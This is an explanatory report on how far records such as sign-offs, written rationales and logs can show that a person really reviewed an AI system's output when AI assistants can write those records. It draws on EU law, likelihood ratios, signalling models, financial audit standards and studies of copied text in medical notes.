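# Evidence of human oversight when AI can write the record

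## Human oversight of AI and the records it leaves

Human oversight of AI means people watch what an AI system does, evaluate its outputs and step in when something is wrong. Hospitals, software companies and public offices rely on it as a safeguard, and European law requires it for some uses. Outsiders can rarely observe the overseer at work, so organisations usually show that oversight took place with records such as signatures, written reasons, review comments or log entries. AI assistants can now produce many of these records, which makes it harder to know what they prove.

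The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight more fully in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS concentrates on oversight while the system is running, because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect.

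### Three cases and their records

A first example is a doctor who sees a patient while an AI scribe, a type of software, records the consultation and drafts the clinical note. Afterwards the doctor opens the draft in the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to write, store and sign notes. The doctor corrects any errors and signs the note.

In a software company, an AI coding agent plans and writes a change to a program, then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code. An engineer reads the differences between the old and new code, asks for fixes and approves the change. Practice varies a good deal. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use such agents, 12 of them at a single large technology company. One developer read and approved every line, while another let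 the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Few watched agents work, and most oversight came afterwards, when developers read the changes, ran tests or asked another language model to judge the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Developers also found it slow to understand code they had not written, and each round of fixes meant reviewing everything again.

In the third case, an official confirms an AI recommendation about a person. According to the EDPS, Poland's public employment service worked this way between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the result.

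An oversight artefact is any record offered as evidence that a person reviewed an AI system's output or action. All three cases leave the same six kinds of artefact.

| Artefact | Doctor | Engineer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale: why the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected something | A line on why a proposed diagnosis was dropped | An explanation of why the change is safe to merge | The reasons in the decision letter |
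| Comment | A query to a colleague in the chart | A remark on one line of code | A remark in the case file |
| Sign-off: a recorded act of approval | Electronic signature | Click on "approve" | Confirmation of the recommendation |
| Log entry: an automatic record of who did what, and when | Times of opening and signing the note | Time of approval, and the account behind it | Times of opening and closing the case |
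| Edit | The difference between draft and signed note | Code the engineer rewrote before merging | A corrected fact about the person |
| Override: a decision to reject or change what the AI proposed | A deleted diagnosis | A declined pull request | A different category |

Most people who later depend on these records, such as insurers, did not witness the events recorded. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a fact sheet from the agency that runs the US public health-insurance programme Medicare, warns that claims reviewers look for signed and dated documentation and may refuse payment without it. A July 2025 update explicitly covers AI. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a practitioner must sign a record transcribed by AI software to authenticate it.

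Courts and regulators read the records even later, often because a patient or job seeker has challenged a decision. By then, the file may be the main evidence of how the reviewer reached that decision. Managers use the same records to run the work, counting approvals and tracking turnaround times.

Developers have a different interest in these records because they use reviewers' judgements to train or adjust models. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that lets reviewers flag faulty AI reasoning and explain the errors. The tool logs this feedback and uses it to improve later evaluations. If a reviewer had another AI write the feedback, the developers would be training on AI-written feedback that they believed came from a person.

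### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets out its main oversight rule in Article 14, which covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
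- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

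The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and their previous date was 2 August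 2026, according to the National Law Review. For certain high-risk systems that public authorities use, the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The official's system could well fall under Annex III, depending on what it decides. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, so the engineer's review would be a matter of company policy.

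Article 14 is mostly about what an overseer is able to do, and it contains no test for checking afterwards whether the overseer did it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sketches possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The research is not much more specific. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications and found that authors commonly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

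Data-protection law, which already applies, more directly addresses what the person actually did. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A decision falls outside the restriction if a person takes a real part in it, so organisations have a reason to claim that one did. A token gesture is not enough; the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

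The United Kingdom has since written this idea into its own version of the regulation, where a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, presents evidence that employers' automated recruitment tools did more than support decisions. Most employers believed otherwise, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. In one case study, a manager who had been trained to review every candidate's score concentrated on the candidates the tool had marked green, looked at some of the amber ones, and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator classed the red rejections as solely automated, although a person had clicked on each. The same sign-off may therefore record both human and solely automated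 decisions within a single recruitment round.

### Why adding a person does not settle the matter

The recruitment findings fit a wider pattern. The EDPS draws four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the system must let the operator intervene, and the operator must have relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. Many deployments fail at least one. Polish advisers could formally override the system, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched income data to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

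Even a willing and well-supported reviewer is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Over-reliance also depends on how the AI presents its answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters tended to over-rely on an AI assistant's judgement when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence score. It found no sign of over-reliance when raters saw only the evidence or search results, without the AI's judgement.

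### Looking, judging and catching errors

The claim that "a human reviewed it" runs together three questions which have different answers and need different evidence.

**Did a person look?** A person looked if they opened the note, the code change or the case file and read enough of it to form a view. The manager who glanced at the red candidates barely meets this standard, and a Robodebt employee who issued a notice without reading it does not.

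A reviewer can read every word and still adopt the machine's conclusion without forming an independent judgment. A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether this happened. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or they may have weighed each case themselves and agreed because the system was usually right.

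**Would errors have been caught?** An attentive, independent reviewer may still lack the time or expertise to find a mistake. IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on oncologists to notice errors in the cancer treatments it recommended, but the EDPS reports that many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. Errors can also be caught without human oversight, as when an automated test stops a faulty code change that no engineer has read.

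Most artefacts bear on the first question, but people often treat them as answers to all three. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it is less likely to be able to show what was on the clinician's screen, which version of the model was running, or whether intervention was still possible at that moment. A forum post is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the distinction is sound. In a reply, Royce Priem pointed out that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so an organisation that does not record them then cannot reconstruct them later.

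### Delegated review

In the cases so far, the records came from a person, however inattentive. That can't be assumed in delegated review, where an AI assistant carries out all or most of a review recorded under a person's name. The engineer gives a pull request to an assistant, asks for review comments and an approval message, and posts both. The official asks an assistant for reasons that support the recommended category and puts them in the letter. The doctor has a second AI tool check the scribe's draft and signs based on its report.

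Reviewers can use an assistant without delegating the review. An engineer who asks one what an unfamiliar function does, and then reads the code, has still done the review. Delegation depends on who examined the case, and the finished comment may look identical either way.

A heavy workload gives reviewers a motive to delegate, because delegation lets them keep the records complete even when they can't review everything properly themselves. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Thirty code changes a day at twenty minutes each take ten hours. If reviewers have less time than that, some changes go unreviewed or each gets less time. Naito applies the argument to fields with an open population of submitters, such as patent examination and peer review,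 and treats it as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any reviewer with a queue.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, but AI systems do a great deal of reviewing in public. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes a "closed loop" on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in which one AI agent writes a change and another reviews it, though people may also be involved. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of those with any recorded review, 58.77% had reviews only from agents, and agents wrote 71.58% of all review comments. Repository studies summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) report that when people do take part, they often steer the agent rather than inspect its code independently.

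These counts can be too low or too high. A maintainer may read a change and leave no comment, so a missing record does not prove that nobody read it. An engineer who posts an AI assistant's comments from a personal account would probably count as a human reviewer. Peer review shows delegation to AI more directly, because reviewers are supposed to write their own reviews. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote the entire text of 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

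Empty approvals are much older than AI. Reviewers could always click a button without reading, and electronic medical records created a similar problem by making it easy to copy old notes forward. A specific written reason used to be better evidence of review, because the reviewer usually had to know something about the case to write one. An AI assistant with access to the file can now supply those details, so the letter to the job seeker can cite the correct age, qualifications and gap in employment even if the official never opened the file. A record's value as evidence depends on how much more often it appears after a real review than without one, and for written reasons that difference may have narrowed considerably.

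## When a record is evidence that a review took place

Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio to measure how well a piece of evidence separates two accounts of what happened. It is the probability of the evidence if one account is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. For an oversight artefact, the two accounts are that a real review took place and that none did:

likelihood ratio = P(artefact | real review) ÷ P(artefact | no review)

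A ratio above one favours a real review and a ratio below one favours no review. At exactly one, the artefact is no help in deciding between them. The ratio is a measure of how far someone should move from what they believed before seeing the artefact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

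Prior odds describe belief before the evidence and posterior odds describe belief after it. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 9 to 1 mean 90%.

### A rationale before and after AI

Suppose an auditor expects half of the reviews in a team's files to be real. Before AI assistants, a careful rationale appeared in 90% of real reviews and 10% of skipped ones. (The figures here and in later examples are illustrative.) A rationale was therefore 9 times as likely to appear for a real review as for a skipped one (90 ÷ 10 = 9), so finding one moves the odds of a real review from 1:1 to 9:1 and raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

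Now the team gets an assistant that can read the case file. Rationales appear in 95% of files that were really reviewed, because the assistant saves busy reviewers some typing, and in 90% of files where the review was skipped. The ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. Out of 200 files, half of them really reviewed, 185 contain a rationale, and 95 of those were really reviewed. Finding a rationale therefore raises the probability that a review took place from 50% to only about 51%.

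Nearly all of the fall comes from the skipped reviews. An organisation that shows how reliably its conscientious reviewers write rationales has therefore supplied only one of the two probabilities in the ratio. In *R v George*, a murder case the encyclopedia describes, the prosecution relied on a particle of firearm residue from the defendant's coat pocket. Jurors heard that the particle was unlikely to be there if Barry George had not fired the gun, but nobody told them how likely it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which gives a ratio of one, and George won his appeal in 2007.

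A later study of the trial transcript found that the expert had shifted between different pairs of hypotheses, which made the ratio meaningless. An auditor can easily make the same mistake with "a real review", which could mean that the reviewer looked at the work, judged it or caught errors in it. The auditor therefore has to choose one meaning before estimating anything.

The probability that a review took place also depends on the prior. If only one review in ten is real, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and even the old ratio of 9 raises the probability only to 50%. A review with a rationale then has a 50% chance of having been skipped, even though only 10% of skipped reviews contain a rationale. Treating these two percentages as the same is the prosecutor's fallacy, though they happen to be equal for the auditor who started at 50%.

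Even the old rationale was fairly weak evidence by courtroom standards. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, includes a verbal scale for likelihood ratios. For a ratio between about 3 and 10, the expert reports that the observations are "slightly more probable" under one account. For a ratio between about 1 and 3, the observations do not help to decide the matter. If 95% of real reviews contain a rationale, the ratio drops below 3 once about a third of skipped reviews contain one. An auditor can therefore conclude that the rationale is of little use without knowing whether 50% or 90% of skipped reviews contain one.

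### When the rationale is missing

A missing rationale has its own likelihood ratio, which comes from the reviews that lack one.

| | Before AI | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews with a rationale | 90% | 95% |
| Skipped reviews with a rationale | 10% | 90% |
| Ratio if the rationale is present | 9 | 1.06 |
| Probability of a real review if present | 90% | 51% |
| Ratio if the rationale is missing | 0.11 | 0.5 |
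| Probability of a real review if missing | 10% | 33% |

With the assistant, finding a rationale raises the probability that a review took place by about one percentage point, while finding none lowers it by 17. Rationales are nearly as common in skipped reviews (90%) as in real ones (95%), but skipped reviews are twice as likely to lack one (10% versus 5%). The contrast would be sharper if 99% of real reviews and 90% of skipped ones contained a rationale. Real reviews would then be 1.1 times as likely as skipped ones to have a rationale, but skipped reviews would be ten times as likely to lack one.

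However, only 15 of the 200 files lack a rationale, so the auditor learns something about those 15 and almost nothing about the other 185. A factor of two would also count as no help on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, though it may justify opening those 15 files first.

A missing rationale can even be evidence that a review took place. Suppose people who skip reviews have the assistant fill in the rationale box 99% of the time, while genuine reviewers, some of them in a hurry, do so 95% of the time, and the box is otherwise left empty. A missing rationale is then five times as common after a real review as after a skipped one. An auditor therefore has to know something about the team's habits before treating a missing rationale as suspicious.

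### What a record costs to fake

The likelihood ratio depends on how often people who skipped a review still leave a record, which depends partly on how much work the record takes. Spence (1973) modeled this kind of problem in *Job Market Signaling*, which asks how employers can learn about an applicant's productivity from their education when they cannot observe productivity before hiring.

In Spence's example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* is above 1. A Group II worker reaches the threshold if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, even though education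 doesn't affect productivity in this example.

The result depends on what Spence calls the critical assumption, that signalling costs less for more capable people. If education cost both groups y/2, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Costs here include time and psychological strain as well as money.

A record separates reviewers from non-reviewers only if it takes more effort to produce without reviewing. Suppose everyone on a team would spend up to 15 minutes to get credit for a completed review. Someone who has read the case needs five more minutes to write a specific rationale. Someone who hasn't needs 25, because they would first have to find the details, so only the person who has read the case writes one. An AI assistant with access to the file cuts the time to one minute for both, so both submit a rationale. Asking for longer rationales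 won't restore the difference, since the assistant can write two pages almost as quickly as two lines.

Workers in Spence's model have a fixed productivity, but a reviewer decides each time whether to review. When writing a convincing rationale took about as long as reading the case, a reviewer gained little by skipping the review. Now that an AI assistant can write the rationale, skipping saves nearly all of the reading time, so the assistant may increase the number of skipped reviews as well as hide them. If it does, the auditor's prior that a review took place should fall along with the likelihood ratio.

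Spence's employer also finds out after hiring how productive people are, and can correct its beliefs about what education indicates. An organisation that files rationales and never checks the underlying cases gets no such feedback, so it could go on trusting the rationales long after they stopped being informative.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds AI to this kind of model. People of high and low ability produce an artefact, such as a written application, and the recipient cannot tell whether AI helped. AI saves the low-ability group more effort. If standing out then takes the high-ability group more effort than it is worth, the two groups can both end up submitting the same artefact. That artefact has a likelihood ratio of one, so the recipient's estimate of ability stays at the prior. In another outcome, only some of the low-ability group submit the same artefact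 as the high-ability group. The rest reveal their low ability by submitting the bare minimum, which is informative in much the same way as the missing rationale above.

The groups can also remain distinguishable, but the high-ability group may then have to produce much more to stand out. In oversight, this would mean honest reviewers writing longer and longer rationales to prove what a short one used to prove. Vaccari's alternative is evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Enough of this evidence always separates the groups, but a smaller amount may leave some imitators undetected. This is a theoretical result about fixed abilities, so it doesn't show how much supervision a hospital or software team would need. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from a freelancing site to estimate what employers lose when written applications stop signalling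 ability.

### Several artefacts from one assistant

Files often contain more than one artefact. An auditor who finds a rationale, a review comment and a completed checklist will probably be more confident that a review took place than one who finds only the rationale, and sometimes that extra confidence is justified. The encyclopedia gives an example in which a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 200 and a match in hair colour has a ratio of 40. If the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are 1/1,000 × 200 × 40, or 8 to 1. The ratios can be multiplied because the example treats hair colour and genetic profile as independent.

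Artefacts are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether a review took place, finding one does not change the chance of finding the others. They are not independent when the same assistant writes them all. Suppose 100 reviews took place, of which 90 left all three artefacts and 10 left none. In another 100 cases, the reviewer skipped the review. Thirty of these reviewers asked an assistant for all three artefacts, and the other 70 left none.

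The rationale, the comment and the checklist each appear in 90% of real reviews and 30% of skipped ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that a review took place and finds all three should become 75% confident, because 90 of the 120 files with the full set come from real reviews. The rationale alone would justify the same confidence, and the comment and the checklist add nothing to it because one request to the assistant produced all three. Multiplying the ratios (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) would wrongly give 96%, because it treats the artefacts as independent. If they were, fewer than 3 of the 100 skipped reviews would contain the full set, but 30 do.

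The Forensic Science Regulator calls this mistake "double-counting", and it has had serious consequences in court. Sally Clark's two sons died in infancy, and a paediatrician testified that the chance of one natural infant death in a family like theirs was 1 in 8,543. He squared the figure to get 1 in 73 million for two, although genes or a shared environment could make a second death more likely. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

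A reviewer might try to avoid the problem by asking several different AI models to check the case. Their reports would still not be evidence that a person looked. They could be evidence that the output is correct, but less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of ten AI judges, built from five openly available models with two prompts each, on pairs of answers where the better one was known. They converted the overlap in errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

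effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

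In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar pattern with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Some sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only a minority view. Even so, shared difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

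Using different kinds of model helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Agreement within a single family deserves particular caution. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, compared several configurations of one model family and explicitly declined to treat their agreement as independent evidence.

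### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long had to judge records written by people who want to pass the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard on evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, sets out which kinds are generally more reliable:

- evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it alone;
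- evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly;
- original documents are more reliable than copies or converted files;
- the company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

The ranking suits AI-written records because it depends on where evidence comes from, and an assistant can improve the wording of a rationale without changing its source. A polished rationale in the company's own system is still internal evidence, obtained second-hand. An auditor who reads the code change and looks for the bug has direct evidence about the code. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type also cannot make up for poor quality, which was the problem with the three artefacts above.

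The standard also doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. If something suggests that a document may not be genuine, they have to change their procedures or add new ones. An oversight auditor could likewise put less effort into guessing whether AI wrote a comment and more into finding evidence that doesn't depend on the answer.

AS 1105 also describes the limits of other ways of checking. Asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. Watching them work shows only what happened at that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. Auditors can also repeat a procedure themselves, which the standard calls reperformance. When a company gives auditors information it received electronically from outside, they must understand where it came from and test either whether the company altered it or whether the company's controls over it work.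 This requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025).

A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but an auditor of human oversight usually has no comparable outside source. Nobody outside the employment office knows whether the official read the job seeker's file. Oversight auditors will therefore have to rely more on their own checks. The ranking itself is a professional rule of thumb without numbers, so auditors can use it to decide which evidence to prefer but not how far to trust it.

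### What to ask about each artefact

For any artefact, an auditor should ask who produces it, what it costs to fake, and whether the reviewed party can foresee the check.

Because people can delegate reviews, the name on a record doesn't prove who produced it. It helps to check which parts of the record the reviewer could change. Spence distinguishes signals, which job applicants can alter, from fixed indices such as age. Similarly, a reviewer can rewrite a comment but usually cannot change the server's record of when it arrived.

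Judging a record as evidence of a review means comparing how hard it is to fake with how hard it is to produce after a real review, given the tools reviewers have now. Clicking "approve" takes about a second whether or not the person reviewed anything. The comparison can also include the risk of punishment, if a false record is likely to be discovered.

People adapt to checks they can foresee. Once reviewers know that an auditor counts rationales, those who skip reviews have a reason to write rationales anyway, and a ratio estimated beforehand no longer applies. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing experts without their knowledge where possible, and gives more weight to a second opinion from someone who has not seen the first. A planted error works only if the reviewer cannot tell which case contains it. Some checks remain useful even when everyone expects them, because the easiest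 way to pass is to do the review. For example, a doctor has a good reason to read the note if they know that a colleague will ask them about the patient when they have no assistant to hand.

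## Copied and auto-filled text in medical records

Medicine had a version of this problem well before generative AI. Once hospitals moved from paper to electronic health records, a doctor could document a full physical examination in a few seconds, whether or not they had performed one. Such a note describes the doctor's own work rather than oversight of an AI, but people rely on it in the same way. An insurer or a court reads "lungs clear" and infers that someone listened to the patient's chest.

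### How software fills in a note

Hospital doctors usually write a progress note on each patient every day. Much of yesterday's note is still true today, so they copy it forward and update what has changed. If they miss a change, the outdated text stays in. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an intensive care unit. A doctor's note included the words "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, but the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours.

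Templates supply text that nobody wrote for the patient in question. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes how templates work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. When a clinician selects a template, the software inserts generic text, such as a set of physical-examination findings, and the clinician then has to correct anything that doesn't apply. One click on a "normal exam" template can therefore produce a paragraph reporting a normal heart, lungs and abdomen. Text that a template or program inserts by default is called auto-populated text. A doctor can save even more effort with a stock sentence saying that "all other systems" were negative, which covers every part of the body the doctor hasn't listed.

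Templates can also import data from elsewhere in the EHR. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* describes two Seattle teaching hospitals where the daily note template automatically pulls in medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results. Imported results are likely to be accurate because the software takes them straight from the source. But they are poor evidence that the doctor read them, because the template adds them whether or not the doctor does.

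Heavy use of these tools leads to cloned documentation, meaning notes with the same or nearly the same wording as earlier notes or other patients' notes. Copying forward makes a patient's notes resemble one another, while a shared template makes different patients' notes look alike. A reader usually can't tell how each sentence in a finished note got there. In *With electronic medical records, it's little wheat and a lot of chaff* (Center for Health Journalism, 2017), physicians asked whether a patient's heart sounds "were really normal" or whether that finding came from the template the doctor had started with.

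### Saving time and getting paid

Clinicians copy and auto-fill text partly to save time. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported on research in which the clinicians with the longest notes spent the least time writing them. They averaged about 5,300 characters in 5.7 minutes, while another group averaged about 3,600 characters in 6.9 minutes. Grattan and colleagues found that when trainee doctors had more notes to write than usual, they typed a smaller share of the text and took more of it from templates. The correlations were modest (−0.21 for typed text and 0.23 for templated text), and the link with copying was very weak (0.07). But the same paper cites outpatient studies in which clinicians who copied more didn't finish their charts any sooner and sometimes did more of the work after hours.

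Doctors also had a financial motive to use auto-filled text. According to the medical news site MDedge, US billing rules required a doctor who wanted to charge at a certain rate to document a specific number of elements in the physical examination and the review of systems, a series of questions about symptoms in each part of the body. A doctor who clicked to fill in normal examination findings could finish sooner and justify a higher fee. *Electronic Health Records* (2019), a commentary on emergency medicine, warns that the examination and review of systems may be especially prone to error because auto-populated text is so common in them.

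In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) analyzed 2.7 million notes from Oregon Health & Science University. Notes for visits billed at level 4 were about 28% longer than those for level 3, a cheaper category, after adjustment for factors such as the author's experience. This doesn't prove that doctors padded notes to earn more, because a patient with complicated problems may need both a longer note and a more expensive visit. According to the American Medical Association, the history and examination have not determined the billing level of US office visits since January 2021.

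### How much of a note is original

Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017) used software that traced the origin of every character in 23,630 progress notes. The notes came from 460 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) at UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco over eight months of 2016. They typed 18% of the text in a typical note, copied 46% and imported 36%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: 82% of electronic patient progress notes copied, imported*. HealthDay's *Inpatient progress note content often cut and pasted* (2017) reported that residents typed the smallest share and copied the largest.

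That study covered one service at one hospital. Two studies from Oregon also traced the source of the text. They found that clinicians entered similarly small amounts directly but relied on different shortcuts.

| Source | Notes | Entered directly | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Hospital progress notes, 2016 | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Rule and colleagues | Outpatient notes, 2018 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
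| Grattan and colleagues | Residents' intensive-care notes, 2017–2022 | 16% | 50% | 34% |

Outpatient clinicians took most of their text from templates, while hospital doctors, who write about the same patient every day, copied more. In the intensive care unit, the share of residents' text that was copied rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, and the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

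*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022), the largest study, measured repeated text but did not trace how it was entered. It covered 104 million notes on nearly 2 million patients, which Penn Medicine health system staff wrote between 2015 and 2020. The study counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes, and the rest from someone else's.

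The method misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repeated information is probably higher. The study also reports that duplication rose from 33% of text in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Some of this increase may be an artefact of the method, because the collection began in 2015 and the first notes had few earlier ones to match.

A low share of typed text doesn't show that doctors skipped their examinations, because a doctor who examines a patient carefully and finds nothing wrong can truthfully accept the template's normal findings. Grattan and colleagues found a more worrying pattern when they read 173 of the residents' notes closely. The physical-examination section contained copied text in 76% of them, and in 10% the whole section came from another author. Even then, the resident might have repeated the examination and found the same things.

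The reviewer in that study compared the copied text with orders, medication records, radiology reports and similar sources, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. All the errors were in the imaging review or in the assessment and plan, where doctors set out their conclusions and next steps. None of those sources could have shown whether a doctor had listened to a patient's chest, which researchers could find out only by observing the visit.

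### Observers in the emergency department

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, studied fully licensed emergency medicine residents at two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. Observers, mostly trained undergraduates, followed each doctor through ten patient visits at each hospital. They audio-recorded the visits and used a checklist to mark every examination manoeuvre they saw.

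The researchers told the doctors that the study was about how they took histories and performed examinations, so that the doctors wouldn't document more carefully than usual. After learning that it was about the accuracy of their notes, 3 of the 12 doctors withdrew, leaving 9 doctors and 180 encounters.

For the review of systems, the researchers used a list of 14 body systems. Doctors documented a median of 14, but the recordings supported a median of 5. The recordings corroborated 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Part of the gap came from the stock sentence that all other systems were negative, which doctors used in 97 of the 177 notes analyzed. The researchers treated it as a claim that the doctor had covered all 14. When they counted only the systems that doctors had documented directly, the corroborated share rose to 54.2%.

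For the physical examination, the researchers counted only entries that implied something an observer could have noticed. "Lungs clear to auscultation" qualified because it implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not qualify. Observers corroborated 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 body systems with such entries.

If a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers gave doctors the benefit of the doubt, assigning it in whichever way made the conversation look more thorough and the documentation less extensive. The doctors may also have examined patients more carefully than usual because they were being watched, which would have raised the corroborated share.

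### Why "not corroborated" does not mean "false"

An uncorroborated entry is one for which the observers saw or heard no supporting evidence, though they could have missed some. Student observers may not recognise an examination that a doctor does quickly while talking, such as checking how a patient moves. When two of them watched the same examination, they agreed 96.8% of the time, but both could have missed the same subtle manoeuvre. Doctors also sometimes saw patients without an observer present. A senior doctor signed each note and could edit it, so some entries may describe an examination that the senior doctor did separately.

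An entry can also be right about the patient even if nobody did the examination. Most people who come to hospital with stomach pain have normal ears, so a template that reports normal ears will usually be correct. UCLA Health's headline, *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*, therefore went further than the evidence. The researchers studied two sections of the note and checked whether doctors had done what they documented, but not whether the findings were correct.

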